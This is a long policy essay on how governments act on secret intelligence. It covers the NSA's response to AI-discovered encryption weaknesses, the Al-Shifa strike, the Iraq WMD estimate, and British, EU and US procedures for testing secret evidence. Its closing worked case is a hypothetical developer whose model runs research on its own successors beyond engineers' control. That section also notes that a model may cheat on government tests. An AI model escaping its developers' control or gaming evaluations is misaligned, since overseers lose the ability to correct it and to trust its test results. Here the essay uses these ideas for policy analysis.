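The public first heard of the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA and two other federal offices said in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They didn't name the cryptography, and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military networks that day to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum systems. This second notice called the discoveries "a significant threat",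 according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026).

The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and officials didn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that military secrets have to stay secret for decades, so a weakness that won't hurt a bank customer this year could still be serious for the Pentagon.

On December 3 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) wrote in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the companies were to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that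 China might steal the research.

The two companies answered on December 5 in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They said they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They didn't announce a pause or mention that anyone had asked for one.

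The NSA later disputed the reports, saying it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). Both the denial and the newspaper reports could be accurate, since a company can stop one line of research without slowing its other work.

### Whether slowing the research would help

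Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against a slowdown. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepted that companies should be careful about what they disclose, particularly while others need time to protect themselves. But she distinguished this from slowing down discovery itself. People trust an encryption system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. And nobody can assume that a mathematical idea will stay within one country or a handful of companies, so adversaries may find the same weaknesses whether or not American researchers stop looking. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses.)

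The companies cited her argument in their statement, and the citation reads a little like a reply to the request they didn't mention. Their own experience supports her argument, because if two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months of each other, a third could probably do the same.

The best argument for the NSA's request is that a pause would only have to last until vulnerable systems have moved to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and slower organisations will surely take longer. If China's spies are more likely to steal a method than its mathematicians are to discover it, it might be safest not to develop the method any further for a year or two. Whether that is true depends on how far Chinese research has got and how well the companies guard their computers. The NSA may have classified evidence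 about both, but it has published none, so outsiders can't tell whether its request was wise.

A pause also hurts defenders, because without more research they won't know whether they have five months or five years to replace a system.

### Who lacks the information

Ralls and TikTok had to answer government evidence they couldn't see. In the cryptography episode, the companies had the secret information first. Anthropic and OpenAI know more about the weaknesses than anyone and can explain them to the NSA, so they are unlikely to suffer the kind of factual mistake that put WuXi on a blacklist. They may still lack the government's intelligence about China, but they need much less protection from secret evidence than Ralls did.

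People outside the conversation know the least. Banks and hospitals have to decide how quickly to replace their encryption without knowing which of it is weak. The joint statement didn't say whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures, and The Rupture Brief reported that bitcoin's price rose that day and then fell back. A rival developer might be doing the same research without knowing that the NSA considers it dangerous. Independent cryptographers, who would normally check a discovery like this, don't have the findings they need to test the claim that post-quantum standards are unaffected.

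This secrecy is well justified, more so than in most of the earlier cases, because the discovery could itself be used as a weapon. But the outsiders have little legal recourse. A hospital that doesn't know its encryption is weak has no due process claim, because the government hasn't taken anything from it. The companies could sue if officials went too far, but they have a much stronger incentive to stay on good terms with the agency that reviews their models.

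The government and the companies could also make an agreement that benefits them both but not the public. For instance, they might delay a warning about a weakness because the government wants to keep using it for spying and the companies want to avoid bad publicity. There is no sign that this happened in December, and VandeHei wrote that the NSA's warning came sooner than the companies had expected. But if it had happened, outsiders would probably not have found out.

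### Whether developers would report less

A company that expects bad news to lead to a ban has a reason to withhold it. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension of Anthropic's models might affect the industry's compliance with the executive order. That suspension began with Amazon's report on Fable's safeguards, so a cautious executive might conclude that putting such findings in writing is risky.

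So far the evidence suggests the opposite. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their discoveries in the same year as the shutdown, and the known consequence was a request, not an order. The companies also kept some say over what became public. But one episode can't settle the matter, because hidden discoveries don't appear in the news.

Companies have their own reasons to report weaknesses in encryption. They use the same encryption as everyone else, and would look terrible if an attack exploited a weakness they had known about. Concealment is also risky when a competitor may find the same weakness and report it first. Michael's threat could also encourage reporting if developers think that hiding a discovery counts as failing to cooperate. But officials can only punish concealment they find out about, and they may not find out if only a dozen people know of a mathematical result.

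It would be easier for a company not to look for weaknesses at all. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release partly to give defenders more time. No law obviously requires these tests, and a company that came to expect a pause or an export ban after every alarming result could quietly run fewer of them. It would then have no result to withhold from the NSA, which would learn about the weakness later, perhaps from someone else's attack. The government's own tests under the framework might catch some of what the company missed, but only if the company had volunteered the model.

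## Actions on disputed or mistaken intelligence: the Al-Shifa factory and Iraq's weapons

Outsiders can't check whether the NSA was right to fear that China would steal the cryptography research. Nor can they check most secret evidence against companies, because no later event proves it right or wrong. Two American military actions are partial exceptions. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, and the owner paid laboratories to test what was left. In 2003 it invaded Iraq, and its own teams then searched the country for the weapons that intelligence agencies had described. A missile strike or a war is far more serious than a blacklisting, but officials rely on many of the same agencies for both.

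### One soil sample

On August 7, 1998, Osama bin Laden's network bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing hundreds of people. On August 20, President Clinton ordered missile strikes on a training camp in Afghanistan and on the Al-Shifa factory in Khartoum. Judge Thomas Griffith set out the official reasons in the D.C. Circuit's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010). Clinton told the public that the factory was associated with bin Laden's network and was making an ingredient essential for nerve gas. The defense secretary said bin Laden had a financial interest in the factory.

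The ingredient was EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Officials said they had found it in soil near the factory. According to *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999), they had supposedly collected the soil two months before the strike and analysed it a month after collecting it, but they released little else. The journalist Roy Gutman, in a passage reproduced on the website 911plus, wrote that a CIA operative had taken the only sample across the road from the factory. Officials also had a White House memo stating that bin Laden "almost certainly" had access to VX from a plant in Sudan.

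Doubts surfaced within days. Officials had said that EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use, but the agency that oversees the chemical weapons treaty contradicted them, according to a *New York Times* report cited by the World Socialist Web Site (1998), a fierce critic of the strike. Gutman wrote that the State Department's intelligence bureau strongly doubted the evidence and that Clinton wondered whether he had hit the right target. By late September, Whitfield (1998), a Republican congressman, had raised the matter in the House.

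The factory's owner, the Sudanese businessman Salah Idris, alleged that the US government had attacked without knowing who owned it, learned his name within three days, and then let unnamed officials tell reporters that he was a front man for bin Laden. Idris hired a prominent Washington law firm, private investigators and a Boston University chemist, Thomas Tullius, according to *No evidence of chemical weapons at Sudan factory targeted by US* (McLaughlin, 1999).

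European laboratories tested samples from the ruins for EMPTA and for EMPA, the substance it breaks down into, and found neither. The failure to find EMPTA proves little, because when the chemists added some to Sudanese soil, they could recover less than 2 per cent of it after five days. It matters more that they found no EMPA, which probably lasts for years. A similar residue of the nerve agent sarin had survived for four years in soil from a Kurdish village in Iraq.

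Idris paid for these tests, and they can't show what was in soil that the CIA took from somewhere else. Still, they are fairly good evidence that nobody made EMPTA where the laboratories' samples came from. If EMPTA disappears from soil within days, the operative must have found a lot of it or preserved the sample well for the chemical to be detectable a month later. The government could have helped to resolve doubts about the CIA's sample by publishing the quantity found and the storage method, neither of which would obviously have identified the operative. Sudan asked the UN Security Council to order an inspection of the site, but the Council didn't take up the request, according to Human Rights Watch.

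Officials later conceded that the evidence was "not as solid as first portrayed", according to a press account quoted by Encyclopedia.pub. The CIA's public reports on Sudan also grew more cautious. By 2002 the agency wrote that allegations of chemical weapons activity there "were not confirmed", as the Washington Examiner's *An Evolving Assessment* recounts. Madeleine Albright and William Cohen, Clinton's secretaries of state and defense, still defended the strike before the September 11 commission in 2004, OODA Loop (2004) reported.

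Nobody has published proof that the factory made or stored a nerve agent. People still dispute whether the CIA's soil sample contained EMPTA, and whether bin Laden had money in the factory, as one of his money managers reportedly claimed. They also disagree about whether Clinton, who believed that another attack was coming, acted reasonably on what he knew.

### The frozen money and the lawsuit

The Treasury had also frozen about $24 million that Idris held in American bank accounts. He sued in February 1999. In May the government released the money instead of defending the freeze in court, but it did not withdraw what officials had said about him.

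Idris, however, won no compensation for the factory. The Court of Federal Claims rejected his demand for $50 million, the CIA refused to compensate him or retract the allegations, and a compensation bill died in a House committee. By the time his last suit reached the full D.C. Circuit, he was no longer asking for money. He wanted the judges to declare that the government owed him compensation under international law and that officials had defamed him, and to order a retraction.

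All nine judges ruled against Idris in June 2010. Five of them, in an opinion by Griffith, held that his claims raised political questions. To decide whether the strike was "mistaken and not justified", they would have had to invent a standard for how certain a president must be before ordering an attack. They rejected the defamation claim on the same ground because the statements about Idris largely repeated Clinton's justification for the strike. The other four judges would have dismissed the claims as legally too weak to bring. Griffith added that he was not implying that the strike had been justified. Because the case ended at the dismissal stage, the court assumed that Idris's allegations were true, and no judge tested them against the intelligence.

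Griffith distinguished the missile strike from the seizure of property that the government believes belongs to an enemy. Courts can review a seizure, and the Constitution probably requires them to. This explains why Idris succeeded in challenging the freeze but failed when he challenged the accusation itself. The government would have had to justify the freeze to a judge, and it gave up the freeze instead.

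A company that loses a contract or has to sell a business is more like Idris in the dispute over the bank accounts, and the court in *Ralls* later confirmed that such a company can at least challenge the procedure. But Griffith also wrote that Congress can't make judges decide political questions by passing a law that provides for review. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, disagreed. If Griffith is right, courts might refuse to decide whether a foreign buyer threatens national security even if Congress repealed the ban on reviewing the president's findings.

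### The Iraq estimate and its public version

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies. In September 2002, as Congress debated whether to authorise a war, several senators asked for one on Iraq's weapons. The agencies had never written one on that subject, the Senate Intelligence Committee noted in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of its 2004 report. The agencies finished the estimate in about three weeks.

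Stuart Cohen, who oversaw the estimate, later summarised its confidence levels in a defence of it reprinted by ProCon. The analysts had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon. They expected it to have one within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion, search teams found no chemical or biological stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

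"We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs," the analysts admitted in the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002). They also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of those programmes, according to the writer Craig Unger on 911plus. They had some reason to think so, because inspectors had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War how much Iraq had hidden. But this belief meant that finding nothing could never prove them wrong, a difficulty TikTok also faced in the D.C. Circuit.

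The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, seeing no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons programme. Most other agencies believed it had, relying heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else, but agreed on other grounds that the programme was under way. The tubes turned out to be for artillery rockets.

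The government published an unclassified version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the same month. It cut "We judge that" from the opening statement that "Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, and left out the admission about lacking specific information. Readers learned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, but not that these included the centrifuge experts. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks such omissions phrase by phrase.

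It is hard to see how these cuts protected anybody, since revealing that the Energy Department disagreed would not have put any spy in danger. The White House released the classified key judgments only in July 2003, after the invasion. When the National Security Archive (2004), a research group, requested the whole estimate, the CIA sent 93 pages, only 14 of which had any text. Dudding argues in the *Yale Law Journal* that these selective releases amplified the administration's faulty intelligence.

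Companies often receive an unclassified summary in place of the evidence. Officials can mislead them with a summary that is accurate in every fact but omits how sure the analysts were and who disagreed.

### Why the agencies were wrong

The Senate committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgments overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. Analysts had presumed that Iraq had weapons and read ambiguous evidence as support for that view. They also based new assessments on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward, so they could end up treating earlier guesses as fact.

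A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005. The WMD Commission, as people usually call it, found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. Analysts had told the president what they believed, and "they were simply wrong". (The commission had no mandate to examine how politicians used the intelligence.)

The biological weapons judgment depended largely on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile laboratories. German intelligence controlled access to him, and American analysts mostly worked from reports of his interviews. Some CIA officers doubted him, but their doubts didn't reach many of the people who relied on his story. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made it up.

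Analysts noticed more truck activity at suspected chemical weapons sites and inferred that Iraq was producing the weapons again. They saw more activity at least partly because satellites had begun photographing the sites more often. A judge reading the file in private would have had little chance of catching this mistake, but an expert who knew the satellites' schedule could have. For some errors, then, review by a second specialist inside the government is more useful than review by an outsider.

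### Whether secrecy makes evidence more convincing

Readers may also trust a secret document more than it deserves. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments that tested this on American foreign policy. In the first, people gave more weight to secret than to public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. The other two used government documents and varied which ones people believed had been secret.

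*Want your report to be read and believed?* (Roggeveen, 2013) describes one experiment in which participants read two real papers from 1995 about whether the United States should stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department favoured intervening and the National Security Council opposed it. Some participants were told that the first paper had been classified, and others that the second had. Because each paper was labelled classified for some participants, the quality of the papers could not alone explain the difference in ratings.

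*Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports that people in the second experiment rated the quality of secret information at 7.46 on an 11-point scale and public information at 6.93. The difference is statistically significant but only about half a point. People who rated the information more highly also thought better of the decision based on it (correlation 0.41). The reported p-value of 0.003 implies a small sample of roughly fifty people for that comparison. In the third experiment, participants also judged other people's decisions more favourably when those decisions relied on secret information.

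Dick Heuer, a former CIA officer known for his work on the psychology of intelligence, objected in the comments on Richey's article. He argued that preferring secret information is an error only if it is no more accurate than public information, and that the experiments don't show this. He has a point, since a stolen memo may well be better evidence than a newspaper's guess. But a Secret marking reflects the harm a leak could do, so it is a poor guide to accuracy once the reader has the whole document.

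Later studies of the subject include *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023), which examined secrecy alongside source reliability. Nobody seems to have tested judges by giving them the same declaration with and without a Secret marking. Judges who often read such files may be harder to impress than the participants in 2014, or more used to trusting the agencies.

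People who see only a redacted version of the evidence may find it less convincing. Nyhan et al. (2021) gave people official documents refuting a conspiracy theory. Complete documents consistently weakened belief in the theory, while redacted ones did so less or not at all. Anonymous briefings may work better for a government. The two survey experiments in *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) suggest that statements by unnamed officials can raise support for using force, because people infer that the policy is succeeding.

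### Whether two failures prove much

Defenders of the agencies can fairly reply that secret intelligence is often right and that people mostly study the failures. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American and British agencies published blunt assessments of its intentions, as Rovner (2022) recalls in *Intelligence and War*. Those assessments were right. A warning that stops an attack may never become public. The Al-Shifa and Iraq cases therefore can't show how often secret intelligence is wrong, and without that rate nobody can properly calculate how likely a particular secret warning is to be true.

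Mistakes stay hidden too. The invasion revealed the truth about Iraq's weapons, and Idris could afford investigators and chemists to examine the claims about his factory. When intelligence analysts misjudge a foreign buyer, the deal usually collapses quietly and nobody discovers the mistake. The unseen cases include both successes and failures, in unknown proportions.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the questions before they know who will get them right. Friedman (2025) did this with national-security officials from NATO and partner countries and found that they were strongly overconfident. However, the officials were answering test questions and had no time to collect intelligence.

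Known failures can show how mistakes happen, though not how often. In both cases, officials relied heavily on a single source for a central claim, the soil sample in Sudan and Curveball in Iraq. In both, people inside the government had doubts that the public heard about too late or only in weakened form. A judge or a security-cleared special advocate can ask how many independent sources support a claim and which agencies disagree, without publishing the answers.

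## Ways to test secret evidence without publishing it

Britain has appointed special advocates to question secret evidence since 1997. Other legal systems leave the questioning to judges, bar a government from relying on evidence it won't disclose, or make it write a substitute that it can disclose. These procedures differ in whether a company can answer the real allegation, whether anyone independent can test the source, and how long they take.

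### How a British closed hearing works

Parliament created special advocates for deportation cases. In ordinary civil cases a judge could only exclude a secret document altogether, much as under the American state secrets privilege. Ministers complained that this forced them to settle claims they might have won. The *Justice and Security Act 2013* therefore brought closed hearings into the civil courts. They usually run as follows:

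1. The government, or another party, asks the judge to declare that the case is suitable for a closed procedure. The judge must find that someone would otherwise have to disclose material that could damage national security, and that a closed procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. The official notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013* call this an "in principle" decision, because it doesn't settle what happens to any particular document.
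2. The Attorney General appoints a special advocate, who talks to the company and then reads the secret evidence. After that, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *When can a Closed Material Procedure be used?* (2017) explains, the advocate can't speak to the company again. (The judge can make exceptions.)
3. The government asks to withhold particular documents. The company and its lawyers have to leave, and the special advocate argues for more disclosure. The judge must let the government withhold anything that would damage national security, but must also consider ordering a gist.
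4. The trial has open sessions, which the company attends, and closed ones, in which the special advocate questions witnesses and argues on its behalf.
5. The judge publishes an open judgment and may write a closed one, which the company never reads.

If the government refuses a judge's order to disclose material, it can keep the material secret. But the judge can then stop the government from relying on it, or make the government concede the point.

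### How much the government must disclose

In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial after the September 11 attacks. Special advocates had represented them in closed hearings. The court thought an advocate could help, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. It gave the example of an allegation that someone had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. A suspect told this can offer an alibi without learning who informed on him.

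Two of the detainees had seen evidence that they had raised or moved money, but the evidence linking that money to terrorism was secret. The court ruled that they had been unable to challenge their detention effectively.

Later that year the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this reasoning in *AF (No 3)*, a case about three men under control orders, which confined them to their homes for much of the day. The judges held that the government could keep its sources and the details of its evidence secret, but that the hearing was unfair if the government disclosed only general assertions and the secret evidence was decisive, however strong that evidence was. Lord Phillips pointed out that a case that seems unanswerable can sometimes be rebutted. Lord Hoffmann agreed with the outcome only because he felt bound by the European court's ruling, which he thought was wrong.

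The rule can cost the government a case. After the ruling, the Home Secretary revoked AF's control order rather than disclose more.

The courts haven't settled how far the rule protects companies. In 2010 the Court of Appeal applied it to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank under financial restrictions. But in 2011 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. In a later damages claim against the Ministry of Defence, a judge weighed the competing interests and refused to order a fuller gist, according to Counsel's *CF v Ministry of Defence and others*.

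### LetterOne's broadband network

The National Security and Investment Act 2021, Britain's counterpart to the CFIUS law, lets a minister undo a purchase. LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian businessmen, was the first company to challenge a forced sale under the Act in court. In January 2021 it paid £100 for a company that was not yet operating, renamed it Upp, and began building a fibre broadband network in the east of England. In December 2022, ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a minister ordered LetterOne to sell Upp.

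The High Court's *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2024) recounts what officials told LetterOne. The May 2022 notice that opened the review only repeated the statute's words about a possible risk. In October, a letter linked the risk to the group's ultimate owners and listed possible remedies, including a sale. LetterOne's lawyers had already guessed that officials might worry about pressure on the owners and had tried to address that concern. The order described the concern as the owners' "vulnerability to leverage by the Russian State".

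LetterOne learned much more after it sued. The government produced gists of three internal assessments, which showed that officials feared spying through customer data, disruption of the network, and interference in the company's strategy. LetterOne also found that officials had rejected its offer to follow stricter telecoms security rules partly on the mistaken ground that the law behind those rules was aimed at "vendor security". The government's lawyer accepted that this was wrong, but the judge, Mrs Justice Farbey, considered it a minor error that could not affect the result.

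The government first presented the gists in a form that made them look like the complete original documents, and corrected this after another judge, Mr Justice Swift, criticised it. At a closed hearing, Swift also asked for an open statement about the National Cyber Security Centre's part in the decision. LetterOne then learned that two of the centre's telecoms specialists had reviewed the proposed alternatives to a sale and concluded that they would not meaningfully reduce the risks.

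That statement gave the specialists' conclusion but not their reasons, and it came in a letter instead of sworn evidence. Farbey dismissed LetterOne's objection to this as a point of form. A company's engineers could have helped to test this kind of technical opinion.

Farbey ruled for the government in November 2024. LetterOne then sought full compensation for its losses and failed in the Court of Appeal a year later, according to CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation*.

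### FTDI and the unnamed infrastructure

FTDI, a company founded in Glasgow, designs chips for USB connections. In December 2021 a holding company controlled by a Chinese state-backed private equity firm bought 80.2 per cent of it. The High Court's *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025) describes how officials' concerns changed during the review. In May 2024 officials wrote that FTDI's technology might go to China and be used against British security. In August they added that the owner could use its control of FTDI to disrupt critical national infrastructure that relied on the company's products. They didn't identify the infrastructure but linked to a website listing 13 broad sectors.

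FTDI and its owner replied that they couldn't find any British infrastructure that depended on FTDI's chips, and asked for the gist of the specific concern. They also argued that FTDI could not manipulate a chip after selling it. Officials gave no further details, and in November a minister ordered the owner to sell.

Officials had by then advised the minister that an order based on the technology risk would be neither necessary nor proportionate, and recommended a sale because of the infrastructure risk alone. The order still listed both risks, so anyone who relied on it would have spent effort answering an allegation that had not led to the sale.

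The judges held that the order did not state proper reasons, which the Act required, but they let it stand because the minister did have reasons. They also held that the owner's detailed reply showed it had received enough information to give effective instructions, assuming *AF (No 3)* applied at all.

That seems generous to the government. The owner could reply only in general terms, so it was more like the detainees who couldn't see what linked their money to terrorism than like a suspect with dates to check. But the government had an unusually good reason for saying so little. If it feared that a Chinese state-backed owner might sabotage a particular network, naming the network would have told that owner where to look. Officials have less reason to fear this when the company may itself be the victim of a foreign spy.

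### What special advocates can and cannot do

A special advocate can compare secret documents with each other and with the public record, and argue that particular paragraphs are safe to publish. In the FTDI case, the government agreed to disclose more material before the judge let it withhold the rest. Judges rarely describe in their open rulings what an advocate achieved in closed session, so outsiders can't measure how often an advocate's questioning changes the result.

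The main weakness of using special advocates is the ban on talking to the client. Suppose the special advocate for Tarn, the hypothetical maker of railway software, has read the intercepted message about its update server. She would want to ask Tarn's engineers who had access to the server in March, but the question could reveal what the government knows, and an engineer might repeat it to the spy. Officials want the ban for this reason, which is reasonable even if everyone involved is honest.

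The advocate can seek the judge's permission to ask the client a question, but the government sees the request, can object to it, and may learn from it how she plans to attack its case. One remedy would be to let a judge approve harmless questions without showing them to the government's trial lawyers. She could also hide the important question among twenty routine ones about other servers and months.

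Most of Britain's special advocates told the government in 2011 that closed procedures were inherently unfair, and opposed extending them to civil cases. They complained they couldn't in practice call their own witnesses, and the government often disclosed material late. The UK government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* notes that the 2013 Act required an independent review after five years. Advocates told the reviewer that they lacked support staff and had trouble finding earlier closed judgments, which the government's lawyers might know about.

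The lack of expert witnesses is especially serious for technology companies. A good barrister can spot a contradiction between two intelligence reports, but may not know whether a USB chip can shut down a power station. An independent engineer with security clearance could help, even without speaking to the company.

Judges can also test whether a secret needs to be secret. In early 2025 Apple brought a claim over the British government's power to issue "technical capability notices", which can require a company to maintain the means of giving the authorities access to data. The government wanted to keep the claim's existence secret, but the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), which hears complaints about surveillance, refused. The tribunal later held a public hearing, a private one that Apple could attend but campaign groups could not, and a closed one that neither could attend. Its own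 counsel argued for whoever was absent. In November 2026 the tribunal publicly confirmed that Apple had received a notice, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026).

### When a government shows the court nothing

The European Union's highest court dealt with missing evidence in *Kadi II* (2013). The UN had placed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a sanctions list in 2001 over alleged links to al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. The court annulled the freeze in 2008 because the EU had not told him the grounds for it. The European Commission then sent him the UN's short summary of reasons, considered his reply, and listed him again.

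When Kadi won a second time, the court held that EU authorities must support at least one of their reasons with evidence, and can't withhold that evidence from the judges on grounds of secrecy. The judges decide whether there is a good reason to keep it from the person concerned. If there is, they can order a summary for that person, and they consider how far the person's inability to reply in full weakens the evidence. If the authority doesn't show them the evidence, they must decide "solely on the material which has been disclosed to them", in a passage quoted by Courthouse News.

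According to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013), the judges considered each allegation alongside Kadi's answer and found none of them substantiated. The Commission had frozen his money on the basis of the UN's summary and had no other evidence to give the court. A government that acts against a company because of an ally's warning could also find that it has no underlying evidence to give a court.

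*Kadi II* gives officials a strong incentive to obtain the underlying evidence before they act. But a court may have to release someone from sanctions even though good evidence exists in another country's files. In 2012 an American judge, who had the US Treasury's file, upheld the separate American sanctions on Kadi. The EU procedure also has no special advocate, so the judges must find the weaknesses in secret evidence themselves.

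### Summaries and cleared lawyers in the United States

The *Ralls* rule entitles a company only to unclassified evidence. The Ninth Circuit went further in the case of Al Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon whose assets the Treasury froze in 2004. The court held that the Treasury could rely on classified evidence but had to try to reduce the resulting unfairness, according to Willamette Law Online's *Al Haramain Islamic v. U.S. Dept of Treasury* (2011). The Treasury could have given the charity an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance read the file. The court accepted that neither might be possible in some cases.

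A cleared lawyer can't tell the client what is in the file, but often knows the client's business far better than an appointed advocate would. The government might worry that a lawyer who keeps advising the company will accidentally reveal something in the file. In Al Haramain's case, the known leak came from the Treasury, which mistakenly gave the charity's lawyers a classified document along with unclassified ones. Justia's *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. et al v. Bush et al* reproduces a ruling from the separate lawsuit that followed.

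The charity still lost its due process claim. The Department of Justice (2012) told Congress that the court found the Treasury had given the charity inadequate notice and no substitute for the classified evidence, but held that these failures were harmless. The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, requires less disclosure, but in *Hesai* it refused to treat the lack of a chance to respond as harmless.

The Justice Department did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, so it binds only courts in the western states. It would have applied to Anthropic's California lawsuit if the Pentagon had relied on classified evidence there. But challenges to CFIUS orders and section 4713 exclusions must go to the D.C. Circuit, which doesn't have to follow the decision.

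Criminal defendants have stronger protection. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980, partly because defendants could escape prosecution by threatening to reveal secrets at trial. The defence must give notice of any classified information it expects to use, and the judge then decides in private what is relevant and admissible. The government can offer to replace a secret document with a summary or a written admission of the facts the document would tend to prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".

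Prosecutors might admit that a meeting took place in Vienna on May 3 as a substitute for classified evidence that would reveal they had bugged the room. If no substitute is good enough and the Attorney General still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judge can strike testimony, decide the disputed point against the government, or dismiss the charges.

The Act doesn't apply to civil cases, but Congress could write something similar for companies, as Justice Gorsuch hinted in the TikTok case. The government would then have to give a company a usable substitute for the secret evidence or lose the right to rely on that evidence. It would probably object that it can drop a prosecution to protect a source, but can't safely drop an order that keeps a hostile supplier out of a missile system. A judge could partly answer that objection by leaving a narrow emergency order in place while the two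 sides argue over the wording of a summary.

Congress has also created something close to a special advocate. Under a 1996 law, a permanent resident facing deportation in the Alien Terrorist Removal Court can have a lawyer with a security clearance challenge secret evidence in private. The court received its first case only in 2026 (Vladeck 2026, *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's First Case*), so the United States has almost no experience of how well this works.

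### How long the procedures take

| Case | What the affected party learned | Who examined secret evidence in court | From official action to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterOne | General risk before the order, gists after suing | Judges and special advocates | 23 months |
| FTDI | General risk, without the infrastructure concerned | Judges and special advocates | Under 9 months |
| *Kadi II* | The UN's summary of reasons | Nobody, because the EU had none to show | More than 4 years |
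| Al Haramain | Incomplete notice, no summary of the classified evidence | Judges | About 8 years |

Ordinary litigation took up much of this time. In the FTDI case, the judge decided what the government could withhold only about five weeks after it first requested a closed procedure. Even that would be too slow for a company like Tarn, whose customers may leave within days. LetterOne had sold Upp ten months before the main hearing, for less than the £143.7 million it had invested.

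A gist sent before the decision would help more. When the Supreme Court struck down the Treasury's restrictions on Bank Mellat in 2013, Lord Sumption said he couldn't see why officials should find it harder to disclose material before a decision than afterwards. LetterOne relied on that remark, but Farbey held that the duty to consult a company beforehand is narrower than the duty to disclose evidence in a lawsuit. She also didn't want ministers drawn into endless exchanges with every investor.

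Her concern about delay is fair, but comments on a short gist can be limited to one round. The gists that LetterOne eventually received were, by definition, safe to disclose. Officials finished assessing LetterOne's proposals on November 22, 2022, four weeks before the order. If they had sent a gist of that assessment then, LetterOne could have corrected the mistake about the telecoms rules while the minister could still choose something other than a sale. Officials asked the cyber centre's specialists about the alternatives only in December, with a legal deadline on December 22, so LetterOne would have had little time to challenge the specialists' view. But the Act lets the minister and the buyer agree to extend the deadline.

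## A worked case: secret intelligence that AI progress is accelerating

British officials spent seven months deciding what to do about LetterOne's broadband network. An agency that believed an AI model was building better versions of itself might think it had only days to act. No government has publicly stopped a developer for that reason, so the case below is hypothetical, and its probabilities and costs are invented.

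Larch is an imaginary American AI developer. Intelligence analysts secretly report that an unreleased Larch model now plans and runs most of the research on its own successor, and that Larch produces a new version every few weeks instead of every few months. They worry that Larch's engineers will soon be unable to understand or control what they are building. An agency has the legal power to make Larch stop, and must decide whether to use it before Larch has heard the allegation.

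### What the file could contain

| Kind of report | What it might contain | Why it would be secret | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepts | Foreign spies who have broken into Larch's network describe the model to their superiors | The spies would learn that someone reads their messages | Spies may exaggerate their success or repeat Larch's own boasts |
| An insider | An engineer describes training runs that nobody on the staff designed | Larch could identify and dismiss the engineer | The engineer may know only one team's work, hold a grudge or plan to join a rival |
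| Computing use | Satellite images and power records show a data centre at full load for weeks | The images would reveal what the satellites can detect | Larch may have more customers, or the satellites may have looked more often, as they did in Iraq |
| Test results | In a government test, the model completes research tasks that take an expert a week | Developers could train their models to the test | The model may have cheated, and real research may need skills that the test leaves out |

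Under *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, analysts should describe whatever affects the quality of their sources, including possible deception, the age of the information, and a source's access, motives and bias.

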